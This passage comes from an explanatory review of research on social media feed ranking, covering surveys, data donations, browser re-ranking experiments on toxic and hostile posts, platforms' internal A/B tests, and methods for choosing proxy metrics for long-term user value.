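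Epstein and colleagues say that this mechanism still needs an experimental test. Their data on participants' own behaviour include only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of this engagement, which would be about 65. Values are also an indirect measure of what someone wants to read. A person who ranks caring first may still want to read a news report about a war that expresses concern for security but not caring.

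### Feedback buttons and donated histories

Users also state preferences when they press a platform's feedback buttons. Kaplan and colleagues tested TikTok's button with automated accounts, but Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had already tested YouTube's controls with volunteers for *Does This Button Work?* (2022). Mozilla's extension added a button for rejecting a video. Each volunteer was randomly assigned to a group, which determined whether a click sent YouTube "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", a removal from the watch history or, in the control group, nothing. Mozilla then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. YouTube's controls reduced these recommendations but didn't stop them, and "Don't recommend channel" worked better than "Dislike" or "Not interested".

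Such an extension records only what happens after a volunteer installs it, whereas donated data can cover months of past use, including use on a phone. European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, so TikTok users can request their viewing history and donate it. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) describes its study as the first of its kind on TikTok. Donors could anonymise and edit the file before uploading it.

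TikTok's browsing history does not record how long someone watched each video, according to *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), so researchers have to infer it. If a 15-second video starts at 20:00:00 and the next starts at 20:00:45, the user may have watched the first three times, read the comments or put the phone down. The history also omits videos that TikTok considered but did not show. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), which proposes an audit method for news recommenders, therefore treats preference, exposure and consumption as separate kinds of record and asks auditors to state which claims each can support.

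Donors also choose to take part. *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation* (2024) reports that people's use of the platform and their views on privacy matter more for participation than the wording of the request, which seems to matter little. This can bias the results, since heavy users and people who don't worry about privacy may have unusual feeds.

Donated histories are more informative when researchers combine them with another method. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), by Vombatkere and colleagues, used both donated histories and bots to study how TikTok divides a feed between exploiting a user's known interests and exploring new ones. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) re-tested this and other work with new automated accounts and confirmed only some of the findings. When accounts liked videos at random, TikTok at first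 showed a wider range of topics and concentrated on known interests only after about 1,000 videos. The re-test used TikTok's website, where the system may ignore some actions, so the app may behave differently.

Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, combined donated histories covering 2.65 million videos with ratings from 68 users. Each user browsed TikTok's website for two ten-minute sessions. In one session, a program secretly removed a small, random share of the recommended videos, and users' ratings of the experience soon fell. TikTok's original selection and order therefore seem to have improved these users' experience, even though TikTok learns mostly from behaviour. The sessions were short, and the study does not show whether users were glad afterwards to have spent the time.

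Masood and colleagues also found that recommendations did not immediately reflect what a user had just done. This is compatible with the fast personalisation that Kaplan and colleagues saw, because a ten-minute session at 20 seconds per video covers about 30 videos, far fewer than Kaplan's accounts went through. Masood and colleagues finished collecting data before TikTok's American business changed hands and adopted new terms in January 2026, so their results describe the earlier service.

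### Whether survey answers measure quality

These studies count a gap between behaviour and survey answers as a failure of the feed, on the assumption that the answers are closer to what is good for the user. Economists have usually assumed that behaviour is closer, because a choice uses up time or money while a survey answer commits the respondent to nothing, and respondents may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. On this view, the people who told Milli and colleagues that they did not want angry political tweets were describing the person they would like to be.

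The opposing argument is that people's behaviour on a feed is poor evidence of what they want. People scroll quickly and often react on impulse, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and some struggle to stop. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* classified 27% of its 1,590 survey respondents as highly likely to be addicted to TikTok. If the classification is even roughly right, long viewing times are weak evidence that the service is good for these users.

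Noise in the answers can't explain the political result. Participants get tired when rating about twenty tweets, and some will click carelessly, but they saw the tweets in random order, so careless answers should affect both feeds equally and make a difference harder to detect. Systematic bias is a more serious possibility. If people are embarrassed to admit they enjoy angry tweets, the ranked feed will score worse simply because it contains more of them.

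Twitter's ranking raised the anger of political tweets by 0.30 points on the five-step scale and lowered users' wish to see them by 0.065 points. For embarrassment to explain the whole drop, each step of anger would have to lower the answer by roughly 0.22 points without changing what the person wanted. Embarrassment alone would then lower the answer for an extremely angry tweet by almost 0.9 points compared with a calm one, nearly the distance from "yes" to "indifferent". A bias that large is possible but would be surprising, because the feed built from participants' answers kept the attacks on their opponents, which people trying to look high-minded would presumably have rejected too.

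Still, people may answer differently when they judge a whole feed. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources in a mock feed. Of 38 eligible respondents, 34 showed this gap, and 20 of them provided the final data. When the participants assembled a news feed for an invented person, they chose more reliable sources than those in an engagement-maximising feed and found the result more satisfying. They also deliberately included diverse material, whereas re-ranking by the answers that Milli and colleagues collected for single tweets had removed political opponents.

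Kim and colleagues used an invented person so that participants would feel less pressure to present themselves well, but people may choose worthier reading for someone else than they themselves would enjoy. The sample is small, and the researchers deliberately left out the four people who showed no gap, so the study can explain how people think about the conflict but not how common it is.

Another weakness of asking about single posts is that a post's value depends on what surrounds it. Someone might want each of ten cat videos and still dislike a feed of all ten. The Twitter audit's question about "tweets like" a given one also left participants to decide whether to judge the topic, the tone or the author.

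Evidence from inside the companies gives some support to surveys. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. If the answers were only aspirations, using them in ranking should make people use the service less. But this evidence is the shared opinion of practitioners, and people can also keep returning to a service out of habit.

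In the data from Epstein and colleagues, likes and reposts fitted users' stated values much better than replies did, so a platform could bring its ranking closer to those values by changing the weights on signals it already collects. Milli and colleagues also suggest using surveys and behaviour together.

Even an honest, considered survey answer reflects only the respondent's own interests. Previous research on Facebook had found that ranking by stated preference showed people less from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. Milli and colleagues found that it showed people more from their own political group, which suggests that favouring one's own party is partly a deliberate choice. A reader may want to see a tweet that insults the other party, and that reader's survey answers do not include the views of the people insulted.

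## Field experiments that change the feed

Milli and colleagues asked people about two lists of tweets and learned which they preferred at that moment, but not how reading one of the lists for weeks would affect them. A field experiment can measure this, because researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen users during normal use and leave other users' feeds alone. Comparing recorded feeds doesn't isolate the feed's effect, because people who see more hostile posts also differ in other ways, such as whom they follow.

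### Re-ranking in the browser

Researchers can run field experiments on a feed without the platform's help, because the feed passes through the user's browser before it appears on screen. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to the method. Participants install a browser extension that intercepts each batch of posts the platform sends. The extension forwards the batch to the researchers' server, where a classifier scores every post. The server returns the posts in a new order, sometimes with posts removed or added, and the page displays the result.

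Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, report that their browser extension added about three seconds when a user first opened the feed. They imposed the same delay on the control group, so it could not explain any difference between the groups. Other extensions edit the page itself, deleting a post and moving the next one up.

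The extension also records clicks and viewing time, and it can insert survey questions between posts. Researchers usually record each person's behaviour for a while before changing anything, and then calculate:

effect = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

T₀ and T₁ are the treated group's averages before and after the change, and C₀ and C₁ are the control group's. Suppose treated users go from 20 minutes a day to 17, while the control group goes from 20 to 19 because a holiday has started. The effect is then −2 minutes, not −3.

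An extension can move hostile posts down the feed, which has much the same effect as setting the demotion factor d below 1 for those posts, though it can't change the weights in the platform's scoring rule. Predicted engagement then has less influence on what people see. If engagement falls and users report a better experience, the platform had over-optimised engagement, at least for that kind of post. If engagement falls and users report a worse experience, engagement was tracking something they valued.

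### Hiding toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, recruited mostly through Twitter ads. After two weeks of recording, a browser extension hid toxic text from a random half of them for six weeks without telling them. A classifier estimated the fraction of readers who would call each text toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The extension hid everything that scored above 0.3, though one of the researchers gives the threshold as 0.2 in a summary for ProMarket. It hid 7% of posts, comments and replies, and what treated users saw was on average 73% less toxic than what the control group saw.

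| Outcome | Effect of hiding toxic text | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes a day | −9% |
| Advertisements seen on Facebook | −2.3 a day | −27% |
| Advertisements seen on Twitter | −0.5 a day | −6% |
| Time on 38 other websites | +1.8 minutes a day | +22% |

An index of nine engagement measures fell by 0.054 SD across the three platforms. The toxicity of treated users' own posts and comments also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Hiding 7% of a feed leaves less to read, which might reduce engagement whatever the hidden posts contained. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reply that the mix of topics hardly changed, and that other researchers have altered Facebook feeds without reducing the time people spent there.

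Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue that lower engagement does not necessarily mean users are worse off, because someone may dislike toxic posts and still be unable to resist reading the replies. They tested this in a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although doing so earned them nothing.

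The researchers then asked people how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts in a future task. There was suggestive evidence that people wanted more for reading a hateful post than a neutral one. Profanity made no difference to the amount they asked for, and people found the profane post more entertaining than a similar clean one. Engagement and welfare may therefore have moved in opposite directions for hateful posts, but not for profane ones. In the abstract of their May 2026 revision, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues keep the engagement results but no longer mention welfare.

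A newer experiment casts doubt on whether hiding toxic posts helps readers. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks in a study of 664 desktop users. Symptoms of anxiety and depression, measured with standard questionnaires, worsened by 0.15 SD, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Mental health did not change in one control group that had the same proportion of posts hidden at random, so the disruption of the feed does not explain the result.

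Treated users also became lonelier, by 0.34 SD. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from large accounts, and it was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised by topic. The researchers suggest that users also learn from acquaintances' hostile posts what people in their circle are arguing about, and that the extension removed this information along with the insults.

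If that is right, the drop in engagement in the earlier experiment may mean that users had lost something they valued. The two experiments used different people, and the mental health result needs repeating because it comes from a working paper with a modest sample. Symptoms of depression are also not a direct measure of satisfaction with a feed. Even so, this is the strongest evidence so far against assuming that platforms only harm users by showing them toxic posts.

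### Moving hostile political posts up or down

Piccardi and colleagues moved posts instead of removing them. In July and August 2024 they recruited American users of X who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose feeds were at least 5% political posts. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and support for political violence, and classified a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. After three days of recording, the researchers moved hostile posts far down the feed for a week in one experiment. In a parallel experiment they added hostile posts, taken from other participants' feeds because they could not search all posts on X.

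In all, 1,256 people finished the experiment. Moving hostile posts down cut exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group, and adding them raised exposure by 23%. The table gives the effects on answers, which were on a scale from 0 to 100. All the effects were statistically significant.

| Outcome | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
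| Warmth towards the other party, asked the day after | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Calm and excitement did not change, and the effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

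The 2024 version of the paper reported no significant change in time spent, likes or reshares. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest change. With n people in each group, the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, in SD, is about:

2.8 × √(2(1 − r²)/n)

Here r is the correlation between a person's behaviour before and during the experiment. The experiment that moved hostile posts down had about 360 people per group. Even if r was as high as 0.9, the smallest effect it could detect was about 0.09 SD, larger than the 0.054 SD fall in engagement that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found when they hid toxic text. By the same calculation, that fall was near the smallest effect detectable with 742 people, so its size is uncertain too.

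*Science* published a revised version in 2025 that does report lower engagement. According to ScienceBlog, people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but they engaged with the posts they saw at slightly higher rates. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports drops in time spent and likes.

Engagement and anger therefore fell together, as one would expect if X had over-optimised engagement. The evidence is incomplete, however, because less anger does not necessarily mean a better experience. For example, someone can be angry after reading a post about a corrupt official and still be glad they read it.

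### Five ranking algorithms over six months

The largest browser experiment grew out of a competition for better ranking algorithms. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) selected three entries and added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five algorithms or a control group, and changed feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Two of the algorithms moved up "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as compassion or curiosity, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. Of the other three, one inserted news from credible outlets, one replaced political posts with posts likely to interest both parties, and one replaced them with posts that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.

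The researchers pooled the five groups, as planned, and found that affective polarisation (liking one's own party's supporters and disliking the other's) fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. This result could be due to chance, because the researchers tested ten main outcomes and it is significant only at the 5% level. However, the estimates for all five algorithms pointed in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect on X.

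The new rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased time on X by 0.32 minutes. An index of four questions about recent experiences on social media got worse by 0.038 SD, and well-being did not change detectably. The drop in engagement on Facebook and Reddit came without any sign that users were happier, which counts against the claim that these platforms over-optimise for engagement.

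The increase on X is harder to interpret. None of the five algorithms was designed to hold people's attention, yet together they did so slightly better than X's own ranking. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's ranking is not always the best available for its business, so a change that is good for society does not have to cost the platform money. But the experience index covers social media use in general, so it does not show whether people enjoyed the extra time on X.

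The pooled decline in experience came mostly from two algorithms, the one that added news (−0.068 SD) and the one that challenged stereotypes (−0.064 SD). Both showed people posts from accounts they had not chosen to follow, possibly in place of posts they liked. The algorithm that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD, with no significant decline in experience. Of the five algorithms, it is also the most similar to a platform including predicted harm in its ranking formula. The average decline is therefore weak evidence that users want toxic posts.

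Reducing polarisation may also be worthwhile even if users don't enjoy their feeds more, because other people benefit. A test that compares only engagement and the user's own experience doesn't measure that benefit.

### Replacing the whole ranking

Demoting one kind of post tests only part of a ranking, whereas *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's entire algorithm. The researchers randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the newest-first feed and paid them to keep that setting for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In all, 4,965 people completed the study. An optional extension recorded posts but did not re-rank them.

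Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, switching to the algorithm raised an index of engagement by 0.14 SD but did not detectably change well-being. The published estimate implies a 95% confidence interval for well-being from about 0.04 SD better to 0.10 SD worse, so any improvement was small. This fits the idea that the extra engagement did little for users, but well-being depends on much besides X, and even a feed that people loved might not improve it. Switching the algorithm off lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, not quite significantly, and also left well-being unchanged.

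Turning the algorithm on shifted people's views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, while turning it off had no such effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this difference partly to whom people followed. Users newly exposed to the algorithm followed more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in their newest-first feeds if they switched back. These users' newest-first feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

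Past ranking can considerably distort a newest-first baseline. An experiment that switches the algorithm off can miss these lasting effects, which may help explain why Meta's 2020 election experiments found no political effects. The people who had chosen the newest-first feed may also differ from other users in ways the survey didn't measure.

Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can control the ranking rule. William Brady and colleagues at Northwestern University and the University of Chicago randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second showed the newest posts first, and the third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users who post often.

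According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the newest-first feed. After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared.

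For these users, ranking by engagement did not clearly increase engagement, and they enjoyed the feed less. This supports the view that platforms could improve feeds with little loss of engagement. It does not show the full pattern of over-optimisation, though, and likes and shares do not measure time spent reading. The difference in enjoyment also appeared only after the election, among left-leaning users.

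Sources differ on how the diversified feed worked. Northwestern University says that it made toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more likely. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, says that it did not assess content and only reduced the influence of certain accounts. If Kellogg's description is right, the experiment shows that limiting a few loud accounts is enough to make a feed less toxic. Kellogg also explains that the 20 million posts associated with the study were a sample of Bluesky's overall conversation, and that 6% of them were toxic.

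### Phones, hidden posts and creators

Browser extensions don't change the feed in phone apps, where most social media use happens. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited heavy desktop users, but even they estimated that they spent only 56% of their Facebook time on a computer. Participants who also used the app kept seeing the original ranking there, which probably made the measured effects smaller. People who mainly use a computer may also respond differently from other users.

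An extension can reorder only what the platform sends. In the study by Stray and colleagues, this was the top 30 to 50 items at a time, so the extension could not show a post the platform ranked 200th, even if users would have loved it. The platform also keeps choosing posts by its own rule. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, the platforms kept sending treated users as many toxic posts as before. This makes the effect of hiding posts easier to isolate, but it leaves out a further effect: a platform that adopted the change itself would also learn from users' new behaviour.

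Most of the experiments lasted between one and eight weeks, which may be too short for people to change their habits or leave. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, and argue that their six-month study was long enough to measure how users respond once they have adjusted. Only 3,739 people answered its final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups.

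Like ordinary A/B tests, these experiments could not show how creators would respond if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. Stray and colleagues expect the benefits of a less hostile ranking to grow at that scale, because creators might write less hostile posts. Treated users' own posts became less toxic, which supports that expectation. But creators could also learn to imitate whatever a classifier counts as compassionate or constructive.

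## Platforms' own experiments and internal documents

Companies can change the scoring rule itself for millions of randomly chosen users, on phones as well as in browsers, so the clearest measurements of over-optimisation come from their own experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. Outsiders learn about only a few of these, through company papers, executives' recollections, leaks and lawsuits.

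Most tests last between three days and three months, but companies judge their success over quarters or years, so staff use a short-term proxy to decide whether to launch a change. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four things that a claim to "maximise" something can refer to: the company's headline goals, a team's targets for the next 6 to 12 months, the metrics that decide a launch, or the predictions in the ranking formula. If a company left clicks out of its formula but launched only changes that raised clicks, its feed would still drift towards clicks, and someone reading the formula would not see why.

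### Worse search results, more searches

The best-known case comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% because people searched again when they didn't find what they wanted. Revenue per user rose by over 30% because they clicked on more advertisements when the ordinary results became less useful by comparison. Bing's executives had set query share and revenue per search as long-term goals, so the bug looked like a success by those measures.

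Kohavi and colleagues explained the problem by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a visit that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so the change being tested cannot affect it. Queries per session are ambiguous, because a fall can mean that people found their answer quickly or gave up. Kohavi and colleagues recommended sessions per user as the key metric, since satisfied people come back more often.

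Making a search engine worse can increase searches in the short term but reduce them in the long term. Suppose people normally make 10 visits a month with 2 searches each, or 20 searches a month. A worse version raises searches per visit to 2.4, but after the first month, visits fall by 5% each month. Monthly searches rise to 24 at first, then drop below 20 in the fifth month.

| Month | Visits | Searches | Change from normal | Running total compared with normal |
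|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 24.0 | +20% | +4.0 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 21.7 | +8% | +8.5 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 19.5 | −2% | +8.6 |
| 9 | 6.6 | 15.9 | −20% | −2.5 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 13.7 | −32% | −19.4 |

A two-week test would favour the worse version. The monthly effect turns negative in month 5, but the cumulative effect stays positive until month 9. Visits give a much earlier warning, as they are already down 5% in month 2, when searches are still 14% above normal.

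Kohavi and colleagues inferred that the bug would have driven people away, but did not measure this. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) reports a later experiment in which other Microsoft researchers tested the idea by deliberately making Bing's results worse. According to Sigerson and colleagues, users at first put more effort into rephrasing their searches, then gradually lost confidence and returned less often. Linden (2012) recalled a similar mistake at Amazon, where pop-up ads won A/B tests and stayed up for months before staff could show that the ads were reducing long-term revenue.

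Revenue can jump without making users worse off. Kohavi's later book, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new layout for Bing's ad titles that raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States, without significantly harming the main measures of user experience. Someone who saw only the revenue figures could not have distinguished this change from the bug.

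### YouTube's changing targets

In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking for clicks alone and began to maximise a combination of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's own account that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. YouTube could have rejected the change if it had based the launch decision on clicks.

Watch time also had weaknesses. YouTube later demoted videos that resembled tabloid journalism. Cunningham and colleagues report that people were watching 0.5% less after three weeks, but by three months they were watching more than a random group of users who kept the old ranking (a holdout group). Sigerson and colleagues report that in another experiment, more varied recommendations on the home page raised the number of people who watched at least one video a day, and that the effect grew over more than four months. This result gives some support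 to Besbes and colleagues' theory that platforms show too little variety, although usage rose, whereas the theory predicted a small loss.

YouTube also began asking people what they thought of videos. Because most people never answer, it trained a model to predict each user's response and added the predictions to its ranking. Most people give a video four or five out of five, so one YouTube survey offered mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

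Each of these steps is consistent with YouTube having over-optimised the previous proxy, but the evidence comes from the company itself, which had a reason to present its changes as steady improvement. The evidence is also based on retention and watch time, which can't separate satisfaction from habit.

### Facebook's weights and their reversals

Facebook rebuilt its ranking around "meaningful social interactions" in 2018. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30. An angry argument between strangers under a news story could therefore earn many points, although the stated aim was to show people more posts from friends and family.

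The Washington Post reported the history of one of these weights in October 2021. From 2017, Facebook had counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. It lowered the angry reaction to four likes in 2018 and to zero in September 2020. After the cut to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook did not fall.

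Facebook's surveys gave more favourable results for the 2018 ranking as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 test in which the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. In a separate survey of 100,000 people, those with the new ranking reported the same general well-being as a group that had kept the old one for six months. Like other A/B tests, these comparisons would miss any harm from publishers writing angrier posts to suit the new weights. In 2021 Facebook partly reversed the change by no longer ranking political posts higher when it expected people to comment on or share them.

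In another experiment, Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms, the parts of the formula that lower the score of material such as clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. The clickbait and advertising terms had the largest effects and had apparently been helping the company as well as its users, although the one-month results suggested that they reduced activity.

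The New York Times reported in November 2020 that Facebook had surveyed users about whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to predict which posts they would call bad. Strongly demoting those posts reduced their visibility, but people also opened Facebook less often. The company then tested and launched a weaker demotion, which left more of the objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce the number of sessions.

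This episode shows how Facebook traded one goal against another, which outsiders can hardly infer from a feed. It does not prove that the stronger version would have served users better. A person can call a post bad for the world and still want to know about it, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts made people's mental health worse. Sessions might also have recovered, as YouTube's watch time did after a similar loss.

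### How often short and long run disagree

Despite these reversals, the experts at the 2026 workshop largely agreed that short-term metrics are not usually misleading. In most experiments with both short-term and long-term results, the two effects have the same sign, though not the same size. Microsoft could not find one experiment in which a significant effect had later reversed and become significant in the opposite direction. Google also found that short-term effects usually have the right sign.

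Sigerson and colleagues list three exceptions: changes to content quality or relevance, aggressive ways of making money from games, and some pricing experiments. The first matters most for feeds. It includes YouTube's tabloid videos, Facebook's clickbait terms, and a case in which Facebook sent only relevant notifications. In that case, users spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they spent more than the control group.

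The rarity of reversals also provides only limited reassurance, because the short-term and long-term metrics that companies compare both measure usage. A feed that slowly made people dependent on it would show no reversal. Companies also tend to end experiments early when the effects are very large, so they have little evidence about the long-term effects of the most harmful changes.

### Checking a proxy before relying on it

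The most direct check is a long-running holdout group. Several platforms have kept some users on a roughly newest-first feed for months or years, and Cunningham and colleagues report that these users spent substantially less time on the service and were more likely to leave. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. Engagement ranking therefore keeps people coming back, but the comparison feed is the full commercial ranking, with its quality terms and many other adjustments, so the effect can't all be attributed to predicted engagement. A holdout also becomes hard to interpret when the company keeps adding features for everyone else, because the difference between the groups then includes the effects of those features.

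When nobody can wait that long, analysts can predict the long-term result. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term outcomes, written S, into a prediction of the long-term outcome Y:

index = E[Y | S]

The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the treated and control groups' average index. This estimate is correct only if the treatment affects Y entirely through the outcomes in S, and if the relationship between S and Y is the same in the data used for the prediction. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in California. They found that employment in the first six quarters could substitute for nine years of results, and that using it made standard errors 35% smaller.

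The Bing example shows how the method can fail. People who search a lot probably also return a lot, because they have more to look up. An index based only on the number of searches and fitted to ordinary users' behaviour would therefore predict that worse results increase loyalty. Adding visits to the index would help, but only once visits had begun to fall. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, predictions based on observed behaviour were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

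Netflix has tested the approach on 1,098 test arms. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, used 14 days of data to predict each arm's results at day 63. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the actual results about 95% of the time. However, the index identified only 65% of the changes that the day-63 results showed were worth launching, and about 79% of the changes it favoured were worth launching. If every wrong launch decision counts as a disagreement, these figures imply that fewer than one arm in ten was worth launching, so much of the 95% agreement came from changes with no detectable effect.

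### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

A company with many finished experiments can ask which short-term metric best tracked the long-term outcome. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as:

quality = r / √(1 + noise / spread)

r is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome. Noise is the variance that chance adds to one experiment's estimate of the proxy effect, and spread is the variance of the true proxy effects between experiments. Noise is inversely proportional to the number of users, so the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. The metrics in this table are invented.

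| Proxy | r | Noise / spread with 1 million users | Quality with 1 million users | Quality with 16 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits | 0.8 | 8 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Viewing time | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

In the smaller experiment, viewing time is the better metric, although it is only half as well aligned with the long-term outcome. A team that runs many small tests can therefore have a sound statistical reason to choose a poorly aligned metric. If thousands of launches then depend on that metric, the errors can add up in one direction.

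Tripuraneni and colleagues at Google applied the formula to 307 A/B tests of a commercial recommender. They combined three metrics that experts considered relevant to long-term satisfaction and adjusted the combination according to each test's size. The combined proxy had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an existing method and 0.258 for the best single metric. A quality of 0.302 means the proxy's estimated effect has the right sign about 60% of the time, according to their formula for normally distributed effects that average zero. Staff normally act only on statistically significant results, which should be right more often.

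Past experiments can also make a proxy look like a better predictor of long-term effects than it is. If one group contains more enthusiastic users by chance, both its viewing time and its return visits will be higher, even when the change being tested did nothing. Analysts can check for this by shuffling the group labels and recalculating, since any relationship that remains comes from noise. They can also split each experiment in half and compare the proxy effect in one half with the long-term effect in the other, because the true effect is the same in both halves while the chance differences between users are not.

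*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) checked a new proxy against 123 past Netflix tests. Netflix then adopted the proxy and calculated it for 257 tests. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) works out how much weight to give a proxy relative to the long-term metric itself. Even a well-tested proxy can fail once staff aim for it. One workshop participant described a metric that counted users active on day 7, which a team could raise by sending everyone a notification every seven days.

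A proxy may also be right on average and wrong for particular groups. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposed a reliability score that takes this into account:

R = 0.6C + 0.2D + 0.2(1 − F)

C is the correlation between proxy effects and long-term effects, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. D is the share of experiments in which the two effects had the same sign. F, the fragility rate, is the share of user segments in which the proxy moved in the opposite direction to the overall long-term result. The best proxy scored 0.80 on advertising data, with an F of 13%, and 0.62 on data from a short-video app, with an F of 68%.

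The score needs much stronger testing before an auditor could rely on it. Amudala built the 80 synthetic experiments from two public datasets, and the long-term effect was positive in 79 of them. Launching every change without looking at any proxy would have been as accurate as using the recommended proxy. The definition of F is also questionable. If a change helps most people but drives away heavy users, a proxy that correctly drops among heavy users counts as fragile. Comparing each segment's proxy with the same segment's long-term result would avoid this.

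### Estimating value from several signals

All these methods take the company's long-term metric as the goal. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) instead treats value to the user as a hidden yes-or-no variable and estimates it from behaviour on Twitter. Belli worked for Twitter, Milli was an intern there and Hardt was a paid consultant.

Their method needs one action, called an anchor, whose meaning is fairly certain. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody who presses it values the tweet. They then drew a network showing which actions depend on others. For example, a user has to open a notification before replying to the tweet. Using three days of data on notifications to millions of users, the model estimated the probability that someone valued a tweet, given what they did. The probability started at 50%, and a click raised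 it to 65% and a reply to 93%.

The result depends heavily on the network. In an earlier version, a click lowered the probability to 32%. People often click on a tweet to find out what it is before they press "See less often", and the model had treated these clicks as evidence of dislike. The researchers noticed the problem because the result looked unreasonable, and fixed it by adding the missing link between clicking and pressing "See less often".

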